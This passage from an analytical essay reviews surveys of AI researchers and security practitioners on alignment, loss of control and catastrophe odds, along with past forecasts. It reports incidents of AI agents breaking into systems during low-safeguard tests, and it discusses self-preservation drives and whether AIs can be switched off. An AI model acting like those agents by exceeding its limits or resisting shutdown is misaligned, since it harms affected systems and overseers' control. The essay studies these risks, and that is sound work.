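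METR has documented dozens more cases across the major companies. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigation. A log would be much more useful if it also recorded how many agents had run, on what kind of task and with which safeguards, because researchers could then compare one model's failure rate with its successor's.

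These cases are hard to apply to ordinary use because safeguards were missing. Most of the known incidents happened in tests of hacking skill, where companies deliberately remove protections and set tasks that reward breaking in. An agent that books flights for a customer has a task that gives it less reason to attack anyone, and more software monitors it, so its failure rate is probably much lower. But companies also run their newest models internally, often for months, before customers can use them. In July, the agents with the fewest safeguards were running on a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

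## Surveys and past predictions

Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has run four surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences, asking nearly the same questions each time. In October 2023 it emailed 18,459 working addresses and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) includes a survey question about whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choice, meaning a correct account of its internal decision-making that people can understand. Of the 912 people who answered, only 20% gave this better than even odds. The median answer was "unlikely" (a 10–40% chance).

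Researchers were more hopeful about 2043, with a median answer of a 50% chance that people could by then trust at least some leading systems to explain their actions accurately. This is an easier test, because a few trustworthy systems would pass it, so the extra 15 years may explain only part of the difference. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Grace and colleagues also report the respondents' combined forecast of a 50% chance that machines outperform people at every task by 2047. As a group, researchers therefore expected machines to be close to outperforming people at everything when there was still only an even chance that any leading system could be trusted to explain its actions. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI systems are opaque only at an early stage of development.

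These forecasts predate the Jacobian lens and most other recent work on reading activations, so researchers might answer differently today. But models still leave reasons out of their answers, and little time is left for the optimistic minority's forecast to come true by 2028.

### Alignment and the demand for safety research

AI Impacts also asked about the alignment problem, after showing respondents a summary by Stuart Russell of why highly advanced AI might be dangerous (*ai impacts 2023 expert survey on progress in ai* quotes the passage). Reading the summary first may have raised the ratings. Even so, 41% called alignment a "very important problem", which was not the top of the scale. *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, an online essay, calls it crazy not to put alignment "among the most important problems in the field". A reader replied with the maxim that a problem is important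 when someone has a reasonable way to attack it, whatever its consequences. Some respondents may have used the word in that sense, so a modest rating could mean that they thought the problem was intractable rather than harmless.

In 2016, 47% of researchers surveyed wanted the field to give safety research a higher priority. The figure was 68% in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) and 72% in AI Impacts' survey of December 2024. The samples differ, so the size of the increase is uncertain. But someone who expected ordinary progress to make AI safe would have little reason to ask for more safety research, so most researchers seem to reject the claim that the risks will shrink unaided. They could still believe that the risks will shrink if enough people work on them. The 2024 respondents split almost evenly between wanting faster progress (34%), the current pace (29%)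 and slower progress (34%), so their support for safety research does not amount to a call for delay.

No survey seems to have asked researchers directly whether technical progress will resolve the security risks of AI. A useful survey would ask at least two questions about each risk. The first is whether the risk will be larger or smaller in ten years if companies keep improving their models but do no extra safety work. The second is whether it will be larger or smaller if they also double their spending on safety. The difference between the answers would show how much of a respondent's optimism depends on extra safety work.

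### The chance of catastrophe

AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the answers. The answers predate all of the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, so the survey is a poor guide to what researchers think now. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the results, and the Hungarian business site Portfolio gives many of the figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) ("It is not only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid"). AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies (10%), of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake.

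| Survey | Respondents | Year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

In eight years, researchers' expected wait for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people fell from 45 years to 18. The forecast date moved earlier all three times. New information should move an unbiased forecast later about as often as earlier, so this suggests that researchers had been underestimating the pace of progress. The dates also depend heavily on the question. When AI Impacts asked the 2024 respondents about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2098, although machines that do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job.

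The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, when the mean was 18.3%. Because people tend to give round numbers, a median can double when only a modest share of them change their answers. Aaron Scher of MIRI told the broadcaster TVW that the median researcher sees about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all", although the question also covered outcomes in which people survive but lose power.

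Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that framing the question around extinction promotes the idea of an existential threat. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. Portfolio reports a mean of 18.2% in 2024 across all three versions of the question, almost the same as for the general version alone, which suggests that the exact wording mattered little. Worried people may also be more likely to reply, which is harder to rule out. Grace and colleagues checked the 2023 survey for this and found that most groups responded at similar rates, but such a check can compare only traits that are also known for the people who did not reply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of a different bias, towards people who are optimistic about the field's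 potential.

Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard, asked a version of the extinction question beforehand, gave a mean answer of 50.5%. The mean among AI researchers in 2023 was 16.2%.

Even a perfect sample would not show whether the risk is temporary, because a respondent's estimate depends on both how hard they think the problem is and how much effort they expect people to put into solving it. Suppose one researcher thinks the chance of catastrophe would be 50% if nobody worked on safety, but expects safety work to reduce it to 10%. Another thinks the chance is 10% whatever anyone does. Both would answer 10%, though only the first thinks safety research reduces the risk.

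Some researchers have asked for risk estimates that depend on what people do. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts gave a 10% chance of more than a million deaths, or over $100 billion in losses, within five years if nobody introduces more safeguards. The figure apparently comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 people. Of the 826 whose invitations the researchers could track, 20% completed it. Respondents qualified largely by working on AI governance or risk, so they had probably thought harder about the subject than most AI researchers, and were probably already more worried.

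### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind such estimates. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and got 111 responses, two-thirds of them from academics. They rated nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are five of them:

| Statement | Share who agreed | Average rating, safety researchers | Average rating, academics |
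|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 |

The answers formed two clusters, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People in the first tended to think that AI will have no goals of its own, that people can switch it off and that others exaggerate the danger. Someone who believes this has good reason to expect failures to stay small enough to learn from. The academics and the safety researchers were fairly close on whether advanced AI will try to preserve itself but much further apart on whether people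 could still turn it off, so the main disagreement may be about control rather than AI's goals.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. In the survey, 63% of respondents knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same things, such as their own survival. Those who knew more about it were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. It may also arise because people who already worry about AI read more about it. Respondents each read one of four short passages during the survey, with no clear effect on their opinions, which is some evidence against Field's explanation. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, so the estimates of differences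 between professions are rough.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. This is further reason to doubt that researchers simply expect progress to help. Leike's plan for aligning superintelligence relies on much the same ability. Seventeen of the 25 also expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at programming and research for internal use, which would leave outsiders with less evidence about the most capable models.

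### National security practitioners

People who would have to respond to an AI emergency are worried too. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Of these, 87% work or have worked for the US government. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter asking for a pause in AI training, supported the survey.

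The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, but respondents disagreed widely, with the middle half of answers running from 15% to 75%. Some of the disagreement may come from the wording, because on a loose reading the July agents had already operated outside human control. The survey closed on July 15, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the estimates were not a reaction to it.

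The practitioners worried most about misuse by adversaries, which 72% ranked among their top three threats. AI researchers have similar priorities. In December 2024, 83% of them were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would make false information easier to spread, while 46% were that concerned about powerful AI with badly set goals. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* ("Researchers warn about the greatest risk of AI") describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, in which most respondents also saw the main risks in how people use AI. A complete solution to misalignment would therefore not resolve many experts' main worry.

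The practitioners considered the largest gaps in defence to be institutional: slow responses, legal frameworks and poor coordination. They expected AI to help cybersecurity defenders, but to help attackers first. When asked whether operators could detect an agent that exceeded its limits, intervene and restore safe behaviour, 48% said it depends entirely on implementation, and another 26% thought it difficult or impossible. If the practitioners are right about the institutional gaps, better models will not close them, though better institutions might. Government officials may notice institutional problems more readily than technical ones, but OpenAI's handling of the warnings before the July attack supports the practitioners' view.

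### Predictions that a problem would be solved

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned. The July 2027 deadline has not passed, but Leike titled his 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*. There has been more progress on the team's plan to build an automated alignment researcher. AI agents have since found good remedies for well-defined faults, but not for the harder problems the team was meant to solve.

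Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, predicted in June 2023 that hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) would be largely eliminated by 2025. He was wrong. In September 2025 OpenAI researchers wrote that hallucinations persisted even in the best systems, partly because common tests score a lucky guess higher than an admission of ignorance. This should have been one of the easier forecasts to get right, because customers dislike mistakes and mistakes are the risk most likely to shrink as models improve. Amodei's 2027 target for interpretability is still open.

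### Predictions of harm

Some warnings have also been wrong. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. It released the full version that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Criminals did later use stronger models for fraud, so the warning was premature.

Leike says his 2025 memo about models trained heavily with reinforcement learning has also held up poorly. The researchers who ran the laboratory trial with novices planned it on the assumption that AI would roughly double the success rate on their main measure, but they found no sign of a benefit on that measure.

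Forecasts of dangerous capability have more often been too low. AISI, for example, raised its estimate of how fast cyber skills grow, and two models then exceeded the faster trend. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected the longest software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time to grow from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. That implies a doubling about every seven months, which will look low if software skills grow as fast as cyber skills have.

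There are too few of these cases to show which side forecasts better, and they were obviously chosen because people remember them. But they suggest that people can be right about the direction of change and badly wrong about its timing. Suleyman expected a remedy too soon, and OpenAI expected GPT-2 to cause harm that only later models caused.

Forecasts of human extinction can never be scored fairly, because nobody would be left to score them if it happened. If people survive the coming decades, whoever gave the lowest chance of extinction will have the best record, even if the danger was real and people were lucky. Changes of mind such as Dalrymple's can't be scored for the same reasons. Forecasters can build a useful record only on smaller events that will be settled within a year or two, such as whether an outside auditor finds a planted fault in a new model.
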